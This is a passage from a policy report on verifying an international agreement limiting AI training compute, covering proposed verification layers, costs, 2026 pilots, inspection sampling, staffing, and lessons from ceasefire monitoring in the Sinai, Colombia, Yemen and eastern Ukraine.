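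Cankaya therefore wants extensive testing before deployment, so that both sides know what ordinary faults look like, and agreed steps for investigating the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular job, then demand more intrusive checks. After that, they might ask the operator to pause the computers. In the sampling described above, inspectors could also re-run the disputed stretch several times on different machines, which should expose a random fault fairly quickly.

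### Three ways to build the system

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The first three are security features inside the chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each complete layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so verification could still work if one layer failed.

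A complete verification layer has to show four things: that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues argue that a system is only about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a rational cheat would evade the easiest one. An excellent method of re-running declared jobs would therefore add little security if nobody was looking for undeclared chips.

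The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concentrates on a narrower scheme. Operators would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres to record fingerprints of the work, and the checks would take place in a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and continued to guard. The initiative deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers can train large models across many small sites, methods improve quickly, and the agreement has to cover even secret military and intelligence work. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones, but states that exempted military sites might not need one so demanding.

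MIRI puts more emphasis on access and thinks human inspectors can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

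MIRI's argument is convincing for counting chips and checking cables, but weaker for establishing what a chip is doing, because an inspector standing beside the machine cannot see that. Inspectors could still confirm that a hall was switched off or watch engineers load an approved program. But a state that allowed this much access would face a greater risk of espionage than one that accepted the Oxford scheme.

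The three proposals have much in common, partly because some of the same people wrote them. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Aaron Scher contributed to both the Oxford and MIRI papers. The proposals' agreement that verification is possible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

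The Oxford researchers judged in July 2025 that rules on data centre computation could not yet be verified but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort, though they also write more optimistically of "a few years". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of its other methods would need years of research. Baker and colleagues give no overall timetable, but consider whistleblower programmes and interviews much closer to ready than the technical layers. How well these would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

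Cankaya's design target is a system that operators could install in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The installation time does not include development. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the chips in the example hall would cost $300 million, so the monitoring equipment would have to cost less than $30 million and ideally less than $3 million.

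Replacing insecure chips would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. States therefore have a strong reason to begin with devices they can attach to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a first demonstration of the gateway device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

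### Pilots in 2026

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is developing a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The pilot might eventually test, for example, whether a group of chips is running only finished models, or whether a company is using the same model that passed its safety tests.

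A second project puts more emphasis on trying to break the system. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month trial at a government-funded research institute, using 16 H100 chips in two servers. The system is meant to establish where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's testers decide how to attack it and do not show Lucid their plan in advance. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

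That arrangement should produce better evidence than a company's test of its own product. But the example hall has 625 times as many chips, and Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It describes its system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent. In the example hall, a 10 per cent error over 90 days would be about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, which is acceptable under the illustrative cap but three times the limit in MIRI's draft.

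Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the underlying methods of re-running had advanced well, while physical security, audits and the secure installation of taps were behind schedule. Cankaya's *Research Note* lists some basic engineering questions about taps, such as whether a signal remains strong enough after a device splits it and whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time. Lucid offers researchers free space to try out monitoring equipment in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish what they find (Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*). The space is one cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips.

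If governments wanted a verified limit on training immediately, they would have to rely mainly on physical measures. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that they would probably have to shut data centres down, and that better tools would later allow the centres to reopen. Closing every data centre may be unnecessary if inspectors can restrict the connections between chips, but it would be difficult to keep large training halls open with the tools available in December 2026.

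### The chance of finding a violation

Inspectors would not have to visit every hall each month to have a good chance of finding a lasting violation. Suppose that operators have declared 200 halls and that five of them break the rules. Each month, inspectors choose 20 halls at random. To escape, all five must be among the 180 halls that the inspectors do not choose:

chance of missing all five = 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 ≈ 0.59

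The inspectors therefore have about a 41 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five in a month. If they draw a fresh sample every month, their chance of visiting at least one within six months is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.59⁶).

Both figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they visit, and the second also assumes that the violations continue for six months. Other assumptions give quite different results.

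| Assumption changed | Chance of detection in one month | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 96% |
| Inspectors recognise a violation on only half of visits | 23% | 79% |
| Inspectors visit 10 halls a month | 23% | 79% |
| Only one hall breaks the rules | 10% | 47% |
| The five halls are undeclared | 0% | 0% |

Better tests and more visits can substitute for each other. Inspectors who miss half the violations they encounter do about as well as perfect inspectors who make half as many visits.

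The six-month figure would be misleading for a single prohibited training run, which could last only 29 days in the earlier example. Good records can make up for much of the problem of short runs, because inspectors could examine a run's fingerprints after it had finished. Without such records, inspectors would have to arrive during the run.

If inspectors chose only halls they had not yet visited, they would cover 120 different halls, which would raise the six-month chance to 99 per cent. But an operator whose hall had just been inspected would know that no inspector was due for months. Mixing the two methods would probably be better, so that every hall faced some chance of an immediate second visit.

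None of these checks would help inspectors find an undeclared site. If five halls were missing from the register, inspectors could visit all 200 declared halls every day and still not find them. They would have to search from outside, with the methods described earlier. According to the estimate in the discussion of remote sensing, investigators might be unable to trace about a million chips, enough to fill 100 halls of 10,000 chips each.

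### Finding enough inspectors

Twenty visits a month would not require a large organisation. If each team of six spent about a week at each hall and completed three visits a month, seven teams, or 42 inspectors, could do the work. The UN was allowed up to 136 military observers in Georgia, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors for the whole world.

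Stationing inspectors at sites continuously would take many more people. Keeping two on duty day and night requires about ten staff, after allowing for shifts and leave. The 75 large sites in Epoch AI's directory would then need 750 staff, or 2,250 if each had as many inspectors as Votkinsk. MIRI's reliance on access would therefore require less new technology but many more staff. Either approach would need automation to check the records, since Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day even with sparse sampling.

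The harder problem would be finding people with the right skills. Governments usually lend military observers to the UN and keep paying their salaries, and most armies have officers who can recognise a tank or read a map. Far fewer people can judge whether the records of a training run are plausible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, so it already loses experienced staff. AI inspectors would have to keep learning, because the technology changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

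Most inspectors would not need those skills. People trained like military observers could count servers, check seals and inspect cables, while a small central group of specialists designed the tests and investigated unexplained results. Ten specialists would cost between $5 million and $30 million a year at industry rates. The higher figure is close to UNSCOM's entire annual budget but small compared with the $300 million worth of chips in a single hall.

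Some specialists might accept lower pay because they believe in the work. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But signing a statement is much easier than giving up most of a salary. An inspectorate would also need experts from several countries, including China. It could borrow engineers from companies for a year or two, if it kept them away from their employers' sites and those of direct competitors.

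## Who should do the monitoring, and who should see the results?

Inspectors may work for the parties, a third country or an international institution. That choice, and the choice of who receives their data, affects who believes them. In the Sinai desert in the 1970s, the United States ran the sensors and sent its reports to both sides. In Colombia, officers from the two sides investigated incidents together under a UN chair. A similar joint committee in Yemen stopped meeting after little more than a year.

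### American sensors in the Sinai

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967. Under a disengagement agreement of September 1975, it gave up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for tanks across the desert. Israel wanted early warning of any Egyptian advance through the passes, but it did not want to rely on the UN, because UN observers had left the Sinai at Egypt's request shortly before the 1967 war. Israel proposed the Americans instead, and Egypt agreed. According to a US State Department history, *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said afterwards that "we were not particularly anxious to play this role".

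Several monitors then worked alongside one another. A UN force of 4,200 troops, with 124 observers, held the buffer zone and inspected the limited-force zones on either side every two weeks. The US Sinai Field Mission, with up to 200 American civilians, watched the passes and inspected the surveillance stations that Egypt and Israel each kept in the buffer zone. American aircraft photographed the whole area every 7 to 10 days.

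The field mission placed 200 to 300 sensors in four fields at the ends of the two passes, according to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998). Most detected ground vibrations, and the US Army had already used several of the types in Vietnam. The sensors were unclassified and sent their signals by unencrypted radio. Vannoni argues that this simplicity helped because Egypt and Israel could understand the equipment, whereas a more advanced system might have looked like a cover for spying.

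### How an alert became a violation

The sensors went off about 200 times a day. Gazelles, camels, low-flying aircraft and jogging UN soldiers all triggered them. Rodents also gnawed the connectors to get at salt left by the operators' hands. Most alerts came from vehicles and aircraft that had permission to be there, so the main task was to tell these alerts apart from the rest.

The vibration sensors stood in rows of three at right angles to the road. A heavy vehicle set off the farther sensors as well as the nearest, so an operator reading the paper chart could estimate its size, speed and direction. Two operators in a watch station then looked for the vehicle with binoculars or a telescope. They could identify one up to 20 km away by day and 5 km at night. The UN told the mission in advance which convoys to expect. If the operators could not identify something suspicious, a UN patrol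 went to look.

When monitors found an unauthorised movement, they radioed the base camp, where a State Department officer signed the report. The same text then went by teletype simultaneously to the Egyptian and Israeli governments and two UN headquarters, within five minutes. The Americans had planned to alert the two sides through their stations in the buffer zone, but Egypt and Israel insisted on direct lines to their ministries.

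Even a harmless unauthorised crossing counted as a violation, and the mission's staff seldom used their discretion. Reported violations then went to a joint commission, a standing body where Egypt and Israel dealt with them. It met every month, or whenever either country asked, and the UN's chief coordinator in the Middle East chaired it.

Between February 1976 and January 1980 the mission reported 90 violations:

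| Attributed to | Violations |
|---|---|
| Israel | 67 |
| Egypt (both for prohibited weapons) | 2 |
| Unidentified aircraft | 19 |
| Unidentified people | 2 |

All 90 were minor. *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, says the parties corrected most of them quickly.

Israel looks far less compliant than Egypt in the table in large part because of where the sensors were. The eastern sensor fields bordered the Israeli zone, so an Israeli driver who strayed over the line set them off immediately. On the other side, an Egyptian could go about 8 km into the buffer zone before reaching the area the Americans monitored. Israel had asked for the western sensors to be placed farther west, but the United States refused because the agreement did not provide for it.

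### Equal access to the photographs

Under a 1974 disengagement agreement, the UN force could see American aerial images only when one side complained of a violation. From 1975 it received the same information from the flights as Egypt and Israel did. UN inspections improved, and the UN could point out at the joint commission where it lacked information and ask for more. White House notes from August 1975, filed with Leppert's *Report on Conversation with Rep. Wayne Hays (D-Ohio)*, record that a contact in Congress thought sharing the data with the UN was essential to avoid a charge of favouring Israel.

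Egypt and Israel had equal but not full access to the information. American experts interpreted the images, and Vannoni says the United States filtered the information before distributing it. This was easier for Egypt and Israel to tolerate because both flew their own reconnaissance missions up to the middle of the zone. The public saw much less, and the main official account was a report to Congress every six months. One of these, Carter's *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission* (1978), reported 22 minor violations for the period.

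It is hard to tell how much of the mission's value came from its monitoring and how much from the presence of Americans. Congressional auditors concluded in 1977 that fewer people could have run the equipment, and that the American presence mattered more than the surveillance. The UN force's commander, General Ensio Siilasvuo, thought the sensors added very little security. When American officials asked in 1977 about hiring staff from other countries, Egypt and Israel both firmly opposed the idea.

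The UN force left in 1979 because the Soviet Union opposed renewing its mandate. Egypt, Israel and the United States then created their own organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which took over in 1982 and did not need the Security Council's approval. The three countries planned to split its running costs equally from 1983. The MFO still operates, and its *News & Media* records a meeting with all three governments in January 2026. But governments can refuse access to a monitor outside the UN, just as they can to a UN one. Israel Hayom (2025) quotes an unnamed Israeli official as saying that Egypt had refused to let the MFO inspect tunnels in the Sinai, though this is one side's account.

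### Joint teams in Colombia

In 2016 the Colombian government made peace with the FARC-EP, a guerrilla army it had fought for more than five decades. Mixed teams of government, FARC-EP and unarmed UN observers monitored the ceasefire. The UN observers led every team, settled disputes and wrote the reports, under a clause of the agreement reproduced by the contract database Law Insider.

In September 2017, the UN mission had 428 UN observers from 19 countries, working from 9 regional and 26 local sites (United Nations, 2017). Local teams documented incidents. Regional and national units confirmed what had happened and sent recommendations to both sides (Law Insider, *Resolution of disputes for the BDCCH and LA*). The teams received 491 requests to look into incidents and completed 473.

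| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Outside the teams' mandate | 331 |
| Non-compliance through misinterpretation or poor coordination | 78 |
| Minor violation | 54 |
| Serious violation | 10 |

About 30 per cent of the cases, 142 in all, concerned the ceasefire. More than half of these came from misunderstandings, which a team with members from both sides is well placed to resolve. Most of the violations involved FARC-EP members moving around, government forces entering the security zones, or lapses in controlling access to the camps.

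The teams also published findings that named the side at fault. The UN Mission in Colombia's *Report of the Tripartite Monitoring and Verification Mechanism* (2017) covers six incidents. Government forces had operated less than 3 km from a FARC-EP site, and soldiers had driven into another. The FARC-EP had committed one serious violation, an attack on a deserter that killed a woman who was with him. It had also committed two lesser violations involving armed members away from their camps. The report gave contact details for an officer from each of the three components. A side can less easily dismiss a finding as enemy propaganda when its own officer has put their name to it.

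The joint teams still depended on the parties. In the sixth case, the alleged sexual abuse of a girl by a soldier, they could not yet say whether the ceasefire rules applied because they were waiting for information from the government. They made their finding on the deserter after the FARC-EP had admitted responsibility. The government also provided many of the goods and services the teams used, and shared the cost with the UN.

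The UN handled the weapons itself. It collected 8,994 arms, stored them in its own containers and began disabling them in a central warehouse. The FARC-EP also disclosed more than 1,000 arms caches. The UN had cleared 750 of them by its deadline, and the Colombian army took over the rest. The UN, assessing its own work, considers that the partnership did not compromise the mission's independence. The model has lasted, and a Colombian protocol of December 2025, *Protocolo para el Seguimiento, Monitoreo y Verificación de los Compromisos de Paz*, sets up a similar arrangement with another armed group and a mission from the Organization of American States, which is to report every two months.

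### A committee that needed both sides

In December 2018 the Yemeni government and the Houthi movement agreed in Stockholm to a ceasefire around the Red Sea port of Hodeidah. A UN-chaired committee of officers from both sides was to oversee the withdrawal of their forces. In 2019 the committee opened joint observation posts along the front line. In March 2020 a sniper shot a government liaison officer at one of them. The officer later died, the government suspended its participation, and the committee stopped meeting.

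The UN mission in Hodeidah continued alone. It patrolled the area's three ports and spoke to each side separately, but it was based in Houthi territory and needed Houthi permission to travel. It could not investigate incidents jointly when only one side would take part. Forces allied with the government did not tell the mission before they pulled back from the city in November 2021.

In January 2026 the Security Council extended the mission for a final two months, and its mandate ended on 31 March. The office of the UN envoy to Yemen took over the committee. In June the committee's chair met the Houthi representative in Sanaa to discuss reviving the agreement, according to NewsYemen's *UN Meetings with the Houthis in Sanaa to Revive the Hodeidah Agreement*, an Arabic report hostile to the Houthis. In late November the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis told civilians to leave the port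 for their safety, according to Al Watan's *Coalition* (2026).

On paper, the committee was much like the Colombian teams. The main difference was probably that the FARC-EP and the Colombian government had decided to end their war, while the two sides in Yemen had agreed on only one part of the front. But the Yemeni arrangement also had a design flaw, because either side could stop the joint work by staying away.

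### Who has inspected in the past

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 99 arms control treaty verification mechanisms in the Uppsala dataset by who carries out the inspections.

| Type of agreement | Mechanisms | The parties inspect each other | An institution inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 61 | 95% | 5% |
| Multilateral | 38 | 53% | 47% |

Treaties created about half of the multilateral institutions, and the others already existed. Institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. They explain the overall pattern by the number of parties, since two states can organise mutual inspections fairly easily but a large group would struggle to. A neutral body's findings are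 also harder to dismiss as political.

That explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell from the counts which type of inspector works better. They record what negotiators wrote into agreements, not how many inspections took place or violations inspectors caught. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested, would count the same as a mechanism inspectors used every week. The mechanisms are also not independent examples, since 99 of them come from only 31 agreements, or 33 by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count. The figures also leave out every treaty that failed because the parties could not agree on inspectors.

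Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. This may be sensible, but their data are not enough to show that it is, because the treaties mostly cover states checking other states rather than private companies.

### Applying the cases to AI

An agreement between the United States and China would need different arrangements from one with dozens of members. The table gives one possible design for each, inferred from the cases above.

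| | United States and China | Many members |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the sensors | Joint teams with a neutral leader | The institution's own staff |
| Who receives the data | Both governments and the neutral leader, at the same time | The institution and the inspected state; other members get the findings |
| What is published | Regular totals, and confirmed breaches with each side's reply | The same, for every member |
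| Who decides on a violation | A joint commission; if it is deadlocked, each government judges for itself | An elected council, using the inspectors' findings |

### Sensors and data between two rivals

On the model of most bilateral treaties, American and Chinese inspectors would visit each other's data centres. They would have the expertise, and each government would trust its own people. But each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and every disputed finding would be one government's word against the other's. A joint team led by someone from a third country, perhaps one without a leading AI laboratory, would help more with disputed findings than with suspicions of spying. Such a team could also staff the jointly guarded data centre in the Oxford proposal. The Sinai solution is not available because no outside power has the influence over Washington and Beijing that the United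 States had over Egypt and Israel.

Each side would worry about what was inside the other's instruments. One remedy is random selection. The inspectors could bring ten identical power meters, and the host could pick one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors had hidden a spying device in one meter, the host would have a 90 per cent chance of taking that meter apart, though it would still have to recognise the device. The inspectors would then need to seal the installed meter against tampering by the host.

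The teletype rule from the Sinai would carry over well. Each meter could send the same digitally signed readings to both governments and the team leader, so that nobody could alter them or see them first. Both sides should also have the software that turns readings into alerts. Otherwise whoever ran it could filter the information, as the United States could with its aerial photographs. The readings should be limited in detail, because very detailed ones could reveal an operator's secrets. In the simulations described earlier, two readings a second were enough.

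Simultaneous alerts were useful in the Sinai because the violator could call back a stray vehicle before anybody fired, but a company training a prohibited model would use the same warning to hide evidence. The remedy is to collect the evidence before any alert, by having operators submit fingerprints of their records as each job runs, and to share alerts but not the timing of surprise visits. With those protections, inspectors could give the operator of the 10,000-chip hall a day to explain an alert, because the hall could perform only about 3.5 × 10^23 more operations in that time, or 3.5 per cent of the illustrative cap.

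Agreements should also say what happens if one side stops attending. Given what happened in Hodeidah, they should let the neutral leader keep inspecting and reporting with whichever side remains, and require the meters to keep transmitting to both capitals. The absent government could still close its own sites to inspectors, but it could not stop the work elsewhere by staying away. The two governments should also found the body by treaty, as Egypt, Israel and the United States did with the MFO, because Russia, Britain or France could veto a Security Council mandate.

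### Who decides between two rivals

Specialists on ceasefires tend to favour joint commissions. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on past wars between states and finds that these commissions appeared to be the most useful way of resolving disputes. It also recommends that outside monitors have their own sensors, so that they do not depend on what the parties choose to share. It criticises the arrangements in Ukraine between 2014 and 2021, when the international monitors had no mandate to assign responsibility for violations and the agreements had no procedure for judging incidents.

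The Sinai rule that a violation either happened or did not would suit the register of data centres, since a hall is either listed or not. It would suit the compute cap less well, because inspectors would rely on estimates. If their measurements could be wrong by 10 per cent, an estimate of 1.05 × 10^25 operations might mean a run slightly below the cap or well above it. The agreement could treat anything from 0.9 to 1.1 times the cap as a reason to investigate, and only higher figures as a breach. Colombia's categories would also help, because a late form should not count as much as a secret training run in the totals.

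A commission with two members can always deadlock. In Colombia the UN could settle disputes, but the United States and China might not give anyone a casting vote on a matter this important. They might accept a neutral leader who could establish facts, such as how many chips a data hall held, and publish them with each side's response. Each government would then decide whether the other had broken the agreement. Vannoni similarly describes verification in the Sinai as a judgement that only national authorities make.

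### An agreement with many members

Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as membership grows. If every pair of states had its own inspection arrangement, 20 states would need 190 arrangements and 100 states would need 4,950. An international institution would need only one with each member. Its staff could also develop one set of standards for all members, and a small state could accept an international inspector more easily than one from a powerful neighbour. The United States and China might still want to inspect each other as well, because each would be reluctant to rely on an institution to assess its main rival.

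Equal access to data would be a poor rule for a large group. The more governments received detailed records of a data centre, the more likely a leak would be, and states with no AI industry would have little to lose from one. The institution and the inspected state could hold the details, while the other members received the findings. But members should not have to take the findings on trust. The UN General Assembly said in 1988 that disarmament agreements should let parties take part in verification directly or through the UN (United Nations, *Verification in all its aspects*, 1995). Members could nominate inspectors and choose auditors to check the institution's work, including whether it had examined large states as thoroughly as small ones.

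Publishing an unexplained alert at a data centre could move its owner's share price, and anybody who saw the alert early could trade on it. The institution could keep alerts confidential until inspectors had resolved them or a deadline had passed, and then publish the result. The deadline would prevent a government from keeping an embarrassing case open indefinitely. The published totals should also show how closely inspectors had monitored each country. Otherwise, a state with more meters could look worse merely because it allowed more monitoring, as Israel did in the Sinai figures.

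The inspectors should probably not have the final say on whether a state has violated the treaty, because that decision may lead to sanctions or to other members leaving. An elected council could decide, but its members might protect their allies. The treaty could limit this by requiring the institution to publish its findings of fact before the council votes. The council could still vote to excuse an undeclared data centre, but other governments and the public would know that the inspectors had found it.

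## Does monitoring make parties comply?

Ceasefires with outside monitors tend to last longer than ceasefires without them. It is unclear how much of this is due to the monitors, because parties that accept them may already intend to stop fighting. The evidence that cameras and drones improve compliance is even weaker. The mission that relied on them most, in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, recorded nearly 300,000 ceasefire violations in one year and withdrew when Russia invaded.

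### What the statistics show

*Scraps of Paper?* (2003), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, examines how long peace lasts after wars between states. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace breaks down in a given period if it has lasted until then. Small differences in that risk add up over time. In an invented example, a ceasefire with a 2 per cent chance of collapse each month has a 62 per cent chance of surviving two years. Cutting the monthly risk to 1 per cent would raise that chance to 79 per cent.

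Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions all affected how long it lasted. The analysis controlled for other likely explanations, including how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and the two sides' relative strength. But peacekeepers usually do more than monitor, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring.

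The evidence on civil wars is more direct. *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025) cites conflict researcher Govinda Clayton's finding that outside monitors are the factor most strongly correlated with a ceasefire's durability. Verjee, who helped set up the body that oversaw a failed peace agreement in South Sudan, adds that violence often continues even when credible monitors are present, and that researchers have only partly explained how monitors influence the parties.

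Monitors may prevent some kinds of violence better than others. *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports that most ceasefires have minor failures within 10 days, while larger failures tend to come after 65 to 193 days. Outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. The same pattern would be acceptable under an AI agreement, because one huge prohibited training run would matter more than dozens of late declarations.

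Durability is also a loose measure of compliance. In eastern Ukraine a ceasefire was formally in place for about seven years while the two sides kept shooting at each other. A study that recorded only whether full-scale war had resumed would count most of that period as a success.

### The selection problem

Monitors need consent, so the parties partly select themselves into the monitored group. This can make monitoring look effective even when it isn't. Suppose that monitoring has no effect, and that the parties sincerely want to stop fighting in 50 of 100 ceasefires. Sincere parties accept monitors in 80 per cent of cases, and 80 per cent of their ceasefires hold. For insincere parties, both figures are 20 per cent. In this example, 68 per cent of monitored ceasefires would hold, compared with 32 per cent of unmonitored ones.

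| | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere parties | 40 ceasefires, 32 hold | 10 ceasefires, 8 hold |
| Insincere parties | 10 ceasefires, 2 hold | 40 ceasefires, 8 hold |
| Share that hold | 68% | 32% |

The monitored ceasefires are more than twice as likely to hold, although the monitors have contributed nothing.

Fortna considers a version of this objection, that agreements merely reflect how likely the war was to resume. The statistical controls answer only part of it, because researchers can measure who won a war and how many people it killed but can't measure how sincerely a government signed a ceasefire.

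The bias can also make monitoring look less useful than it is, because mediators may press hardest for monitors where trust is lowest, which would fill the monitored group with difficult cases. A randomized experiment could settle the question, but mediators will not assign monitors to wars at random. Monitoring probably helps somewhat, but the correlation alone cannot establish how much.

An AI agreement would have the same problem, because states would choose whether to join. If inspectors found no violations in the first few years, that might mean inspections worked, or only that the states that joined already intended to comply.

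### What sensors could add

Fortna's theory is that agreements preserve peace by changing the parties' incentives, reducing uncertainty about their intentions and managing accidents. Sensors could help with all three, but not by themselves. Drone footage changes incentives only if somebody is willing to act on it, and reduces uncertainty only if both sides see it and believe it. After an accident, it helps only if a monitor can reach the right commander before the other side fires back. Sensors should therefore add most where patrols cannot go, a breach would be serious and someone with authority receives the evidence in time. They should add little where both sides already know what is happening and expect no consequences for a breach.

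Sticher and Verjee's *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (2023) gives a framework for judging whether remote sensing contributes to compliance, and applies it to the Ukraine mission's work before the 2022 invasion. It finds that the sensors let the mission observe much more but had little effect on the parties' behavior.

That is only one case, but advocates of monitoring technology cannot easily dismiss it, because no earlier ceasefire mission had used so much of the technology.

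### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is a regional body whose 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In March 2014 it sent a Special Monitoring Mission of unarmed civilians to Ukraine, shortly after protests turned violent in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. The mission later monitored the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which required Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed armed groups to stop firing and pull back their heavy weapons.

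In December 2021 the mission had 1,299 staff, according to OSCE's *Status Report* (2021). About 680 were monitors, who came from 43 countries, and roughly three quarters of them worked in the east. The mission's budget was around €105 million in 2018.

*Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) reports that the OSCE mission in Ukraine had more than 50 short-range and mid-range drones, and several long-range ones that could fly 160 km and carried infrared cameras. It also had 24 ground camera systems, most of them on masts about six metres tall, and two acoustic sensors. European agencies supplied satellite images. Staff in Kyiv watched the live feeds day and night and extracted clips of violations, sometimes hundreds in a day.

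This equipment let the mission find much more. Between July and September 2019, drones and satellites found about 65 per cent of the weapons it detected in places where the agreements prohibited them, and patrols found 34 per cent. About 60 per cent of the ceasefire violations it recorded happened at night, when the mission considered patrols too dangerous.

The number of violations rose and fell for reasons other than monitoring. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Kyiv Post, and later figures come from the OSCE's *Status Report* and its updates of 10 and 24 January 2022.

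| Period | Violations recorded | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 299,633 | 821 |
| 2020, before the ceasefire of 27 July | About 129,600 | 623 |
| 2020, from 27 July | About 5,200 | 33 |
| 29 November to 12 December 2021 | 7,322 | 523 |
| 13 December 2021 to 9 January 2022 | 5,845 | 209 |
| 10 to 23 January 2022 | 3,049 | 218 |

The daily average fell by 95 per cent when a new ceasefire began in July 2020. The mission already had its drones and cameras, so new technology does not explain the change. The pandemic probably does not explain it either. It cut the number of patrols in the east by about a quarter, but the OSCE says the mission could still observe how the security situation developed. By the end of 2021 much of the violence had returned, although the drones and cameras were still in place.

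The parties' own decisions most likely drove both changes. Monitoring may still have helped the July ceasefire, because each side could check that the other had mostly stopped. But the same monitoring had been available for years without producing that result.

The totals are a crude measure because they add rifle shots to artillery explosions. Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, argue that the mission was good at counting violations but that the counts did little to improve compliance. They recommend using sensors to focus on the important breaches instead of every shot.

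The mission had better results where both sides wanted what a ceasefire would bring, such as a restored water supply, and so had little to gain from breaking it. In 2021 the mission helped them exchange security guarantees so that engineers could repair 101 sites that supplied water, power, gas or communications to more than five million people. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) describes such temporary local arrangements as an underexamined part of the mission's work.

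### Attacks on the equipment

In the mission's early years, one force or another shot at or jammed its drones almost twice a week. The mission stopped flying long-range drones for more than 18 months because of the attacks and slow contract negotiations, and resumed in March 2018. It then lost three more to gunfire or jamming between October 2018 and April 2019. Long-range drones took up almost 17 per cent of its budget in 2016, but at that stage the contractor had to bear the cost of any that failed to return.

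Jamming became routine for the OSCE mission, which reported that 62.5 per cent of its long-range flights over two months in 2021 met interference with their satellite navigation signals. The source could have been anywhere within tens of kilometres, so the mission often could not tell who was responsible. In the two weeks to 12 December 2021, forces on both sides of the line shot at its drones 11 times in total, and drones met probable jamming 92 times. Soldiers also damaged a camera with gunfire that year (OSCE, 2021), and somebody had earlier blinded another with a laser.

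Ground patrols also faced danger and obstruction. In 2017 a paramedic with one patrol died when a vehicle hit what was probably a mine. In 2020 the mission faced almost 850 restrictions on its movement, about 96 per cent of them in areas outside government control (Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021)).

Access appeared to improve during that year, but the mission was sending fewer patrols to the places where they were usually turned away. OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) shows that about 10 per cent of patrols in the east met restrictions in the first half of the year and only 4 per cent in the second. An AI inspectorate could produce a similar apparent improvement by no longer asking to enter difficult sites, so it should publish its access requests as well as the refusals.

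### Why the mission seldom named the violator

The mission had a mandate to establish and report facts. Its leaders took this to mean that they could describe a ceasefire violation but not say who had committed it, even when they knew. Alexander Hug, a former deputy chief monitor, said that deciding guilt and responsibility was not the mission's job.

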